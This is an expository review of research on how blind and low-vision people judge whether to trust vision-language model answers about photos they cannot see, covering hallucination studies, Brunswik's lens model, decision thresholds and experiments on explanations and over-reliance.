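# How people decide whether to rely on a vision-language model's answer when they cannot see the image

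## Asking a model about a picture one cannot see

A vision-language model is a program that takes an image and text, usually a question, and replies in text. Phone apps built on such models let people photograph a medicine bottle or a menu and ask about it. Many users of these apps are blind and cannot see the picture they are asking about. The answer often comes with an explanation, meaning the model's stated reasons for it. These users must then rely on signs other than the picture to decide whether to act on the answer.

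*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such exchange, in which a model received a photo and the question "What period of the day does this photo reflect?" The choices were morning, noon, afternoon and dawn. The model answered "noon", but the correct answer was afternoon. In its explanation, the model said that the sun is at its highest point at noon, that a clock on the side of the building would indicate the time, and that the lighting and shadows suggested the sun was at its peak.

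Someone who has only the text will probably find nothing wrong, because the reasons are consistent and all support the answer. Automatic measures that look only at the text also rated the explanation highly. Someone who can see the photo can easily find the fault, because the shadows do not show a midday sun and the clock is readable. The explanation mentions the clock but does not give the time on it. A reader could notice this omission without the photo, but only if they were already looking for a fault.

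### Who is in this position

Most of the research concerns blind and low-vision people. People with low vision have some sight, and some can read with magnification, so they can check part of what an app tells them. Since 2015, the service Be My Eyes has connected blind and low-vision people with sighted volunteers through the phone's camera. In 2023 it added Be My AI, which answers questions about a photo immediately, without a volunteer. Seeing AI and Envision are similar apps. Aira, a Californian company that employs trained human assistants, now also offers AI descriptions, including through Meta's smart glasses. According to Semafor's *How AI is making assistance for the visually impaired more accessible* (2026), Aira is keeping its human staff because some tasks, such as working out how many stairs are left in a staircase, are still too hard for the AI.

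Most of the questions are ordinary. *App's AI 'Eyes' for Blind Users Fall Short* (Robinson, 2026) describes a blind man who photographed his frying pan about four times to learn whether his sausages had browned. Other people ask about a dosage, a seat number or whether a shirt is clean. Some apps also describe a scene continuously. *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur's AI app helps others 'see' the world* (Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz, 2026) reports that ScribeMe, an app with thousands of users in 140 countries, gave a blind 16-year-old on safari in Kenya a running commentary on the animals around her, including their distance and what they were doing. Continuous commentary leaves the listener little time to question any single claim.

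Sighted people can be in a similar position. Someone who directs a robot in another building may know its surroundings only from the robot's reports, and someone who sends a software agent to shop on a website may never see the pages it acted on. These people can sometimes check the camera feed or a screenshot if they doubt a report, which a blind person cannot usefully do. Experimenters create the same situation when they show sighted participants a question and a model's answer but withhold the image.

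### How a model gets from a photo to an answer

Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, breaks the process into three steps: encode, reason and decode. In a common design, the software first cuts the photo into small squares called patches. If each patch is 16 by 16 pixels, a photo of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches. A component called the visual encoder turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), then uses the other vectors to revise it so that it also reflects the patch's surroundings. The revised vectors are called visual tokens. A clock face that fits within one patch starts out as a single vector.

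A second component converts the visual tokens into a form that a language model can process alongside the words of the question. The language model then writes the reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. If v stands for the visual tokens, q for the question and a₁, a₂ and so on for the tokens of the reply, the probability of a whole reply is a product:

p(a₁, …, aₙ | v, q) = p(a₁ | v, q) × p(a₂ | v, q, a₁) × … × p(aₙ | v, q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

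Each new token therefore depends on the picture, the question and everything the model has written so far. The formula does not fix how much weight the picture gets. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the usual training objective, predicting the next token, contains no incentive to preserve image content in the visual tokens. The picture helps in training only when the correct next word depends on it, which is not the case for a great many words.

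An explanation can read well even when the answer is wrong, because once "noon" is in the text, the model is likely to mention a sun at its peak, whatever the photo shows. In most of their experiments, He and colleagues first asked the model for only an answer, then gave that answer back and asked for the reasoning behind it. They argue that this separation makes the explanation reflect the model's own line of thought. That seems too strong, since the second step asks the model to defend an answer already fixed, and it would defend a wrong answer as well. For one set of difficult questions, they reversed the order so that the answer depended on the reasoning. That ties the two together more closely, but the reasoning can still rest on things that are not in the photo.

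A fluent description proves little, since a model can produce one without receiving a photo. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images from 20 fields without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time without mentioning that the image was missing. The invented details included car number plates and expiry dates. Newer models have since come out, but in these tests newer versions of a model sometimes did this more often than older ones. If a blind user's photo fails to upload, the app may therefore return a description instead of an error message.

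The same team trained a small text-only language model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it scored higher than the leading vision-language models and, on average, more than 10% higher than radiologists. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations. A model can therefore write a convincing account of an X-ray without being able to process images.

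None of this shows that models ignore the pictures they do receive. *Mirage Probes* (2026) examines the internal activity of two open-source models and finds patterns consistent with two kinds of failure. In one, the model behaves as though the image contained visual content that it does not support. In the other, the model answers from language patterns without using the visual information. A user who has only the reply cannot tell whether either failure has occurred, or which one.

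### Four kinds of error

Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, describe four ways in which these answers go wrong. (MLLM stands for multimodal large language model, here another name for a vision-language model.)

A fabricated detail, often called a hallucination, is something in the model's answer that is not in the image. One example is a description of a family picture in a frame that is empty. For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues had 20 blind and low-vision people use an app built on GPT-4o for two weeks. One man who was setting up his office printer got instructions that mentioned built-in braille markings, which the printer did not have.

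In a misreading, the model misidentifies something that is in the image. It mistakes a cleaning product for shampoo, or reads "6mg" as "8mg". He et al. show a case from VizWiz, a dataset of blind people's photos and questions with answers from sighted people. The question was "What is in this bottle?" The sighted people recognised bacon bits. LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a small open model, answered "spices" and added that the person holding the bottle was likely seasoning food.

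An answer can omit something the user needed, such as the warning label on a medicine or the cooking time on a packet. Omissions may be the hardest errors to catch from the text alone, because every sentence in the answer can be true.

The remaining kind is certainty about something ambiguous. A model may state flatly that an outfit matches and is business-casual when people would disagree. Chen and colleagues found that Google's Gemini answered that some clothes "don't really match" when asked whether they matched, but called them "a fairly standard casual combination" when asked whether they went well together. A user who asks only once would not know that different wording could produce the other answer.

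These kinds of error overlap in practice. A participant in the study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues asked whether there was blue mould on his cheese, and the app replied that none was visible, but a friend standing nearby saw some. The error could be classed as a misreading or an omission, and the distinction makes no difference to the person about to eat the cheese. Many errors are also small and appear in long answers that are otherwise right. In the University of Maryland study that Robinson reports on, people typically asked Be My AI questions of 10 to 20 words and got replies more than ten times as long, which they had to listen to from start to finish.

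These problems are more likely when the photographer cannot see the scene or check the photo, and so may not know that the label is out of the frame, the room is too dark or the camera is too close. The object's shape also matters. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite a test in which two older reading aids, Seeing AI and OrCam, recognised every word on flat print such as magazines but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. When asked "What's this?" about one blurry VizWiz photo, the sighted people variously said it showed a room, a television, a laptop and half a computer screen, while a model said it showed a keyboard. It is not clear that any single answer was right.

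Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, collected long answers to 600 visual questions from human experts and six models. The models' answers often contained false visual details, especially when the photo was too blurred to answer the question or did not show what the question asked about. Blind and low-vision readers still found the models' answers plausible, as they did the human ones.

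### The terms for the user's decision

Reliance means accepting an answer and being ready to act on it. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Researchers need to measure these errors separately because a person can avoid one of them entirely without exercising any judgement, by accepting every answer or rejecting every answer.

A model abstains when it declines to answer, for instance because the photo is too blurred. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues counted a reply as an abstention only if it explicitly stated that the app could not provide the information, and they counted technical failures and ignored questions separately. Their app gave a wrong or partly wrong answer to about one in five answerable questions. Its abstentions were an imperfect sign that it could not read an image, because it often declined to read text it classed as sensitive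 and still tended to give a confident-sounding answer when text was unreadable.

Calibration is the match between stated or felt confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. Of answers given with 80% confidence, about eight in ten should be right. Researchers often measure the mismatch as expected calibration error. They sort the answers into groups by confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. The gap is 15 percentage points in the larger group and zero in the smaller, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09. Good calibration alone does not help a user decide which answers to reject. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence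 has an error of zero, but all its answers, right or wrong, have the same stated confidence.

A secondary cue is anything other than the image that a user takes as a sign that an answer is right or wrong. Its validity is how strongly it is in fact associated with correct answers. Its use is how strongly it moves the user's judgement, and the two can come apart. These are the main cues:

- detail and length, where a specific and thorough answer seems to come from a close look at the photo
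- hedging, such as "it appears to be"
- plausibility, meaning how well the answer and its reasons fit together and fit common sense
- stated confidence, such as a remark that there is a 20% chance of error
- agreement between answers, when the user asks again, takes another photo or tries a second app
- past experience of what the app tends to get wrong
- touch and the other senses
- context, as when a description places an accordion in a kitchen

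Detail, hedging and stated confidence are usually part of the model's own text, so they come from the same process that may have produced the error. Checking by touch does not depend on the model, but it works only for things within reach, not for a chart or a picture on social media. Agreement between models is only a partly independent check, since two models can make the same mistake. When the stakes are high, many blind people also ask a sighted person to look at the picture.

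## Why losing the picture changes the decision

A sighted person who doubts an answer about a photo can look at the photo. Someone who cannot see it has to estimate how likely the answer is to be right, then decide whether that likelihood is high enough for what they want to do. Research on explanations, human judgement and mental effort helps show why this is harder, and why people who do it badly may never find out.

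### What an explanation has to make possible

Designers often add explanations to AI advice, hoping people will notice when the advice is wrong. In most experiments this has not worked. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that this is because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify whether the answer is correct.

In their main example, a program states that a path leads from the entrance of a maze to its exit. A person who gets only that statement must trust it blindly, ignore it or solve the maze. If the program also draws the path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which is much faster than solving a large maze. If the line does cross a wall, the maze may still have a solution.

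Most explanations are less useful than the drawn path. Suppose a program judges a film review to be positive and highlights the phrases that influenced it most. The highlighted praise is in the review, but the review may end by calling the film terrible. The person has to read the whole review to find that out, which is the work the program was meant to save them.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. By their classification, the explanation let people verify the program's answer in five of them, and in all five the person and the program together did better than either did alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three did, but people did as well when they saw only the program's answers and confidence scores. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results had been published. They also describe verification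 as a matter of degree, so the line between the two groups isn't sharp.

The people in these examples can see the maze or the review. Without the maze, they could not check a description of the path, because they would have no walls to compare it with. Similarly, a reader of the "noon" explanation who could not see the photo could check that its reasons agreed with one another and with common knowledge about the sun, but not that they agreed with the photo. Fok and Weld relate verification to what the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and John Adamopoulos called demonstrability, which allows one member of a group to convince the others of a correct solution. Demonstrability requires, among other things, enough information to solve the problem. A person without the photo lacks that information, however clear the explanation is.

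A person who cannot see the image can still find reasons to doubt an explanation, such as when it cites long shadows as evidence of noon. But the answer could still be right for the wrong reason, as Fok and Weld point out. A sighted person who distrusts the explanation can work out the answer from the photo, but a blind person cannot.

Many questions about photos also require comparing possible answers. Fok and Weld imagine asking which of a maze's three exits is nearest. They expect that a drawn path to one exit would not help much, and that people would need the shortest path to each. Similarly, reasons for "noon" are of limited use without reasons against "afternoon".

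### Judging an unseen fact through cues

People often have to judge things they cannot verify. A doctor estimates from symptoms how severe a disease is, and an employer estimates from an interview how well an applicant will work. The psychologist Egon Brunswik described such judgements with the lens model, which grew out of an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider. *Brunswik’s Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as having cues between a criterion and a person's judgement of it. The criterion is the fact the person wants to know but cannot observe, and the cues are observable but imperfect signs of it.

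In the lens model, cue validity is called ecological validity, and cue use is called utilisation. Researchers usually measure both as correlations across many cases. They measure accuracy, which Brunswik called achievement, as the correlation between the judgement and the criterion. For someone using an app, the criterion is whether the answer is right, and the cues include its detail, its hedging and how well it fits the surroundings. The person can misjudge the answer because the available cues have low validity, or because he or she gives a cue too much or too little weight.

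Both problems appeared in an early application of the model, which the psychologist Kenneth Hammond published in 1955. Ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between a clinician's estimates and the patients' scores on an IQ test was 0.47. According to Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, some clinicians used invalid cues and others neglected valid ones. Yet a formula that gave the four most valid cues their best weights reached only 0.479, so reweighting those cues would barely have improved the typical clinician's estimates. But the median rose to 0.64 when the clinicians could also read what the patients had said during the test.

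Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, apply the lens model to AI systems. They distinguish a system's actual trustworthiness, which nobody can observe directly, from the trustworthiness a user perceives from cues. The two match only if the cues are relevant, meaning that they indicate how trustworthy the system is, and available to the user. The user must also detect the cues and give them suitable weight.

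A blind person with a phone may run into trouble at any of these points. Blur in the photo is a relevant cue, but it is unavailable unless the app reports it. A hedge in the middle of a long spoken answer is available but easy to miss. A pleasant, humanlike voice is easy to notice and may make the app seem more reliable, though designers can give such a voice to any system, good or bad. Schlicker and colleagues also note that lay people tend to give a few of their own experiences more weight than large-scale test results.

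Their model mostly concerns trust in a system as a whole. They add that users must also decide whether a particular output is one of the errors. A user who knows that an app is right 95% of the time still cannot tell from that figure whether a given answer is among the 5% that are wrong.

### How sure is sure enough

How sure a person needs to be depends on what they could gain or lose. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, B the benefit of acting on a right answer and C the cost of acting on a wrong one. If doing nothing counts as zero, acting is worth pB − (1 − p)C on average. That is more than zero when

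p > C / (B + C)

If a right answer helps as much as a wrong one harms, relying on the answer is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.5. The more harm a mistake does, the closer p has to be to 1.

In an example with invented numbers, a blind man asks an app whether the bottle in his hand is his cough medicine. The app is right about such bottles 80% of the time. Taking the right medicine is worth 1 to him, and taking something else is worth −9. His threshold is therefore 9/(1 + 9), or 90%. At 80%, taking what is in the bottle would be worth −1 on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9), so he should leave it alone.

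Now suppose the answer is detailed, as are 90% of the app's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 80 are right, and 72 of those are detailed. The other 20 are wrong, and 14 of those are detailed. A detailed answer is therefore right in 72 of 86 cases, or about 84%, which is better than 80% but still below his threshold. An answer without detail is right in 8 of 14 cases, or about 57%. He should decline in both cases, so the cue doesn't change his decision.

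A sighted man in the same position can check the answer against the photo. Suppose he confirms 98% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, because he occasionally misreads a label too. Out of 100 answers, he confirms about 78 right ones and one wrong one. An answer he confirms is therefore about 99% likely to be right, so he can take the medicine.

A cue's strength depends on how much more often it appears with right answers than with wrong ones. For detail the ratio is 90 to 70, or about 1.3. For the look it is 98 to 5, or almost 20. Getting from 80% to 90% takes a ratio of 2.25. Three cues as strong as detail would bring the blind man to just under 90%, and a fourth would take him past it, but only if each cue carried separate information. He cannot count on that when all of them come from the same model's text.

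Verification thus differs from other cues in degree, and Fok and Weld's claim is a little too strong. A cue that verifies nothing can still be useful if it moves the probability across the threshold. If the man lost 3 instead of 9 from a mistake, his threshold would be 75%. He would then gain 0.2 on average by acting on every answer, but 0.3 by acting only on the detailed ones. Using a similar idea, He and colleagues show users quality scores next to a model's explanations to provide a cue that tracks correct answers more closely.

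The threshold also affects what counts as a good decision. Researchers commonly call reliance appropriate if the person accepted a right answer or rejected a wrong one. Fok and Weld object that this makes the assessment depend on luck. Someone who accepts an answer that is 99% likely to be right has decided well, even if it turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate if the person accepts the AI's answer when the AI is expected to do better than the person would.

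For a blind user, however, that test is too easy to pass. The man with the bottle can only guess what is in it, so an app that is right 80% of the time does better than he does, but he still should not drink from it. Fok and Weld consider people who can do the task themselves if they reject the advice. The man with the bottle cannot, so he needs the option to leave the question unanswered and a rule that accounts for the stakes.

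### What a check is worth

The man could also ask a neighbour. Suppose the neighbour is never wrong and the app has just given a detailed answer. In 84% of such cases, the neighbour will confirm the answer and the man will gain 1. In the rest, he will put the bottle down and lose nothing. Asking is therefore worth about 0.84, minus the burden on his time, dignity or privacy. Acting at once would lose him 0.63 on average and declining would gain him nothing, so asking is his best choice if that burden is less than about 0.84.

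A check is worth much less to someone who would have acted on the answer anyway. It helps only when the answer is wrong, so its value is (1 − p)C. If the man is asking about the colour of his socks and the loss from a mistake is only 1, a perfect check after the same detailed answer is worth 0.16. If he is asking about medicine but his app is right 98% of the time, the check is worth 0.18. In both cases he may reasonably skip a check that takes some trouble, even though he will sometimes accept a wrong answer. Over-reliance on a single answer is therefore not always a sign of carelessness.

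*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people respond to such costs and benefits. Across five studies, 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI. In the main studies, the AI was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Sometimes the AI also highlighted its path, which went through a wall when its answer was wrong.

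In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which were tedious to solve unaided, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they saw the path. They accepted more when written directions such as "left, up, right" replaced the highlighted path. In an exploratory comparison, the written directions were no better than no explanation. When the rest of the path turned blue after crossing a wall, people accepted no wrong suggestions, though only 15 people saw that version. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

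Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is a strategic choice rather than an unavoidable bias. Their results show that people check more when checking is easy or pays well, but not that people calculate whether checking is worth the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues themselves describe this weighing as subconscious, and a rule of thumb such as "check when it's easy" would produce much the same behaviour.

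The participants could see the maze throughout, and little was at stake, so applying the findings to unseen photos requires an inference. The written directions are probably the closest parallel. They contained everything a person needed to check the answer, but people had to match them to the maze step by step, and many apparently did not bother. A blind person who hears a description of a photo cannot match it to the photo, so a larger reward could only make them more willing to decline the answer or check it some other way.

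### Learning without feedback

The man in the example knew how often his app was right and how often its wrong answers were detailed. Real users have to learn this from experience, which requires finding out which answers were wrong. Brunswik's diagram of the lens model has an arrow from the judgement back to the person, because the results of one judgement can affect later ones. A weather forecaster gets this feedback the next day, but a blind person whose app overlooked a stain on a shirt may wear the shirt all day without hearing about it.

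Suppose the man asks about 100 bottles, the app is wrong about 20 of them, and he discovers two of the errors. He may miss the others because the harm comes late or seems to have another cause. If he assumes that the remaining 98 answers were right, he will estimate that the app is 98% reliable, when it is actually 80% reliable. His estimate is above his threshold of 90%, so he will follow his rule and act on every answer, losing 1 on average each time.

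The feedback users do get can also mislead them. A user who checks only the hedged answers will find some errors and may conclude that hedging signals an error, when the confident answers they never check may be wrong just as often. Users also don't usually find out whether an answer they rejected was correct. Someone who throws away milk because they distrust the app's reading of the date will not learn that the milk was fresh.

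Researchers have the same difficulty when they lack a record of the truth. Dhami and Mumpower describe an early study by Hammond in which clinicians used psychological tests to judge how patients would respond to surgical anaesthesia. Hammond could compare how a medic and a psychologist used the test results, but he could not determine whether either was accurate because there was no objective measure of how the patients actually responded. Similarly, a user who gets the same answer from two apps about a photo may still not know whether it is right.

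Schlicker and colleagues assume that daily use lets people quickly adjust the weight they give to cues. They acknowledge that the change may be for the worse, for instance because habit makes people less attentive. How much the adjustment improves people's judgment must depend on how many errors they discover. Schlicker and colleagues also cite evidence that early errors affect trust more than later ones, so the trust of a user who discovers only a few errors may depend heavily on when those errors occur.

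Before the test, participants in Vasconcelos and colleagues' studies practised with the AI and learned immediately whether each of their answers was right. The researchers added this stage because people in trial runs behaved erratically until they were familiar with the AI. Someone who has just installed an app gets no such practice unless a sighted person goes through the answers with them.

### Where the theory is too simple

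A person who cannot see a photo may still be able to check an answer about it. They can smell whether a bottle holds shampoo or a cleaning product, or feel a printer for braille markings. They may also know what is usually on a particular shelf, or ask someone else, and blind people report using many such methods. These methods don't help much with telling whether a printed dose is 6mg or 8mg when nobody else is there. Whether a person can check therefore depends on the claim as well as on the person, and they may be able to check only some of the claims in a single answer.

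The rule also requires numbers that people rarely have, and small changes in them can reverse the decision. If the harm from taking the wrong medicine were 5 instead of 9, the man's threshold would fall to about 83%, and a detailed answer would be just likely enough to be right for him to rely on it. If 40% of wrong answers were detailed instead of 70%, a detailed answer would be 90% likely to be right, exactly his original threshold. Researchers can measure how often a cue accompanies right and wrong answers, but a person holding a medicine bottle can only guess. The rule is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting what someone will do.

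Declining to act can also do harm. If the man needs his medicine and going without it counts as a loss of 2, acting only has to turn out better than that, so his threshold falls from 90% to 70%. He should then act on a detailed answer, which is about 84% likely to be right, but still not on one without detail, which is 57% likely to be right. People who have nobody to ask and cannot easily put a decision off will reasonably accept answers that others would reject. An experimenter who counts only the wrong answers they accept would record this as over-reliance.

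Finally, the rule treats an answer as either right or wrong. A long description of a food packet may be correct about the brand, flavour and weight but wrong about the expiry date. Someone about to eat the food needs to know how likely the date is to be right, and the correct details may make it seem more reliable than it is.

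## Experiments in which users could check the input, and near relatives in which they could not

Someone who can see a photo should catch most wrong answers about it, but they may not learn what the model is bad at. Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, tested this with 160 people by secretly removing one of a model's abilities.

### A model without colour vision

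The researchers gave the models greyscale versions of colour images. Participants saw the colour originals and did not know about the change. When asked "What season is it?" about a colour photo, the model answered "summer", explaining that the grass was green and the trees were casting shadows. With the greyscale version, it answered "fall", explaining that the trees were green and the grass was dry.

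Sieker and colleagues used only questions that a model answered correctly when the image was in colour and incorrectly when it was in greyscale. Some images were everyday photos and others were computer-generated scenes of simple objects. Half the participants saw only the answers, and the other half also saw the explanations. For each answer, all participants rated from 1 to 5 whether the AI recognised colours, shapes and materials, whether it understood the scene, and how competent it was overall.

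People who could see the image could tell that something had gone wrong, but they did not trace the problem to colour alone. Most gave the model the top rating for colour recognition when it had received colour and the lowest when it had not. Without colour, they also rated it lower for shapes, materials and the scene.

The explanations should have helped people locate the problem. People who saw only the answers gave the greyscale models an average of about 1.7 for colour and 2.2 for shape, while those who also read the explanations gave about 2.2 and 2.8. The gap between the two ratings grew slightly, as would be expected if the explanations improved people's diagnosis. But people who read the explanations also rated the models' colour recognition higher, even though the models had received no colour information.

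Seeing the photo did not prevent this because a photo shows the right answer but gives little evidence of how the model reached a wrong one. A wrong answer about the season could come from missing colour, poor recognition of plants or bad reasoning. The models could also guess colours, since trees are usually green and a question about yellow objects already contains the word "yellow". A participant who compared "the trees are green" with the photo would find the statement correct and might think the model had seen the colour when it had guessed.

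The design also made the diagnosis harder, because each participant saw a mixture of models, with and without colour, and so could not learn how any one model tended to answer. Someone who uses the same app every day has a better chance of learning this, provided they find out which answers were wrong.

Some of the higher ratings may have been deserved, because an explanation that mentions trees and grass is evidence that the model found them. That cannot justify the colour rating, but it makes the rise in the other ratings harder to interpret. The study also measured opinions of the models' abilities, not reliance. The explanations raised the average competence rating from 1.7 to 2.0, which is far from getting users to accept a model's answer. The models were small systems published between 2018 and 2023, so their particular mistakes are outdated.

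### Finding a hidden picture among visible ones

In *Can You Explain That?*, Ray, Yao and colleagues (2019) hid the picture but left people something to compare the answers with. In their main experiment, a player saw five similar images and had to work out which one was the model's secret image by asking it questions. The player started each game with ten points and lost one for each question. The model often answered wrongly, so the player had to decide which answers to believe.

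In some sessions the player also saw explanations. One kind was a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. The other was the model's answers to five related questions, which the player could check for consistency. The player saw these explanations for all five images and could look for the one that best fitted the answer.

Sixty-nine people played 1,469 games. Those who saw explanations in some sessions won 69.3% of their games with explanations and 64.3% without. Ray and colleagues report a larger gain of about eight percentage points because their baseline was the first session, including that of players who never saw explanations. The answers to related questions helped most, raising the win rate from 64.5% to 71.5%. Heat maps alone made no clear difference.

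An example with invented numbers shows how the visible images help. Suppose only the fourth image contains a toilet, and the model reports a toilet in 90% of images that have one and 20% of images that do not. If all five images start out equally likely, a "yes" makes the fourth 53% likely to be the secret one (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 4 × 0.2)). Now suppose the explanation suggests that the model would also report a toilet in the fifth image, perhaps because it mistakes a bathtub for one. The fourth and fifth are then equally likely, at 37.5% each, and the player should ask a question that distinguishes them. In a game that Ray and colleagues describe, a player in this position asked whether there was a sink and then correctly picked the fifth image.

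The explanation was useful there because it made the player less sure. It could do this because the player knew the secret image was one of five and could see all five. A blind person who has taken one of five known tins from a shelf can similarly rule out any answer that fits none of them, but someone photographing an unfamiliar street has no list of possibilities to check the answer against.

Ray and colleagues also asked other people, who could see the secret image, to rate the answers and explanations. Ratings of how correct the explanation and the answer were correlated at 0.37 for related questions and 0.33 for heat maps. The quality of an explanation was therefore a modest guide to whether the answer was right, but players could not observe that quality directly. Players did worse with wrong explanations than with none. In games where most of the answers were wrong, players who received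 at least one reasonably good explanation won more often than players who received none.

In an earlier version with 20 images, about 60 people in teams could use two extra points per question to get explanations. They did so in 61% of games in the first half of play and 91% in the second. They won 47% of games in which they got explanations and 28% of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiment because the players chose when to get explanations, but their choices do show that they thought the help was worth the points.

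### The same explanation with and without its source

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes a fact-checking experiment in which some people saw an explanation alone and others saw it with the text it was based on. The experiment had 80 participants in five groups of 16. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, which other people had written from Wikipedia to be hard to judge.

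One group saw only the claims. A second group also saw ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and a third saw an explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from such passages. A fourth group saw both the passages and the explanation. The last group saw two explanations, one for the claim and one against it.

Without help, people judged 59% of claims correctly. The passages raised this to 73% and the explanation to 74%. People who read the explanation needed about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the passages. On these figures the explanation looks like the better tool, but the average hides what happened when it was wrong:

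| What people saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who saw a wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help. They also spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, so the wrong explanations do not seem to have made them hesitate.

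Whether the passages or the explanations helped people more depends on how often the explanations were right. If the accuracies in the table held generally, and accepting a false claim were as bad as rejecting a true one, the two would help equally when 70% of explanations were right. GPT-3.5's explanations were right 78% of the time, which is why people did slightly better with them than with the passages.

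Adding the passages to the explanation raised accuracy on the wrongly explained claims from 35% to 43%. Si and colleagues say in their introduction that this combination significantly reduced over-reliance, but their test found no significant difference. With 16 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a real benefit. The passages also increased the average time from 1.0 to 2.7 minutes, so people probably read them.

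Even when people saw only the passages, they correctly judged just 54% of the claims that GPT-3.5 had explained wrongly. This was partly because those claims were harder and because the ten passages, which people had to search for evidence, did not always contain all of it.

When people who saw only the explanation resisted a wrong one, the most common reason they gave, in 41% of cases, was that it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 said a claim about where a judge had died and been buried was false, then gave details that supported the claim. Among people who resisted wrong explanations and also had the passages, 64% said they relied on the passages. A blind person could also look for contradictions, but this would not help against a consistent explanation such as the one for "noon".

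Users can also read arguments for both sides without seeing the evidence. Compared with reading a single explanation, this helped when that explanation was wrong, but lowered accuracy from 87% to 73% when it was right. People mostly chose the more convincing side. GPT-3.5 could make the wrong side convincing by inventing a fact, such as that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins, when he ranked fifth. A vision-language model asked to argue for both "6mg" and "8mg" could also invent details of a label.

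*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a larger experiment, with 308 people, in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. This fits what Si's participants said about contradictions.

### Hearing an explanation instead of reading it

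Most experiments present explanations on a screen, whereas many blind people hear them through a screen reader. González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) compared spoken and visual explanations in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*. They assigned 75 crowdworkers to each of seven conditions and gave each person 40 factual questions with answers from a system that searched Wikipedia. Half the answers were right. Accepting a right answer earned 15 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 15 cents, and rejecting an answer cost nothing.

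People who heard only the answer made the correct decision 57.2% of the time. Adding the system's confidence, which the researchers had adjusted to match its actual accuracy more closely, raised this to 68.1%. Also adding one sentence of evidence from Wikipedia raised it to 75.6%. But when people heard the whole passage instead of the sentence, they were right 70.4% of the time, which was not clearly better than with confidence alone.

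People who read the same passage on a screen were right 77.6% of the time. They could reread it or skip to the relevant part, while the listeners had to follow 30 to 40 seconds of speech. Nearly 65% of the listeners found the passage too long, whereas over 85% of the readers found it the right length. People who read a single sentence on screen were right 74.7% of the time. González and colleagues say the long passage worked better than the single sentence, but the difference is too small to support that, and they report only that the p-value was below 0.4.

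The passages were about 100 words long, no longer than a typical reply from Be My AI in the Maryland study. A user who listens to such a reply may therefore miss a clue that a sighted reader of the same text would catch. The size of the effect for blind people is uncertain. González and colleagues do not mention any screen-reader users among their participants, and people who use a screen reader daily often listen at high speed and know how to jump back to a sentence.

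Evidence that sounded relevant but did not support the answer accounted for 60 to 65% of the errors. When asked who the patron saint of adoptive parents is, for example, the system answered Saint Anthony of Padua and cited a sentence about his birth and religious order. The sentence did not mention adoption, but many people accepted the answer.

Another 30 to 35% involved evidence that shared words with the question. For example, when asked how many teams play in baseball's National League, the system answered 30. Its evidence said that the National and American Leagues have 30 teams in total, 15 in each, so people who accepted "30" had just seen or heard the right answer, 15.

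These explanations were probably more useful than those people meet in practice, because González and colleagues had removed questions on which the system was right but its evidence failed to justify the answer. This made missing justification a stronger sign of error than it would otherwise have been. People's impressions were a poor guide to the differences between conditions, since at least 80% of participants in every condition with confidence or an explanation said the responses had helped them decide.

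### Length and hedging when there is nothing to check

Participants in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) were closer to the position of someone who cannot see the image. They saw a question and a language model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. Some of the 301 participants got multiple-choice exam questions on specialist subjects, which few of them could answer unaided. The others got trivia questions and were told not to look anything up.

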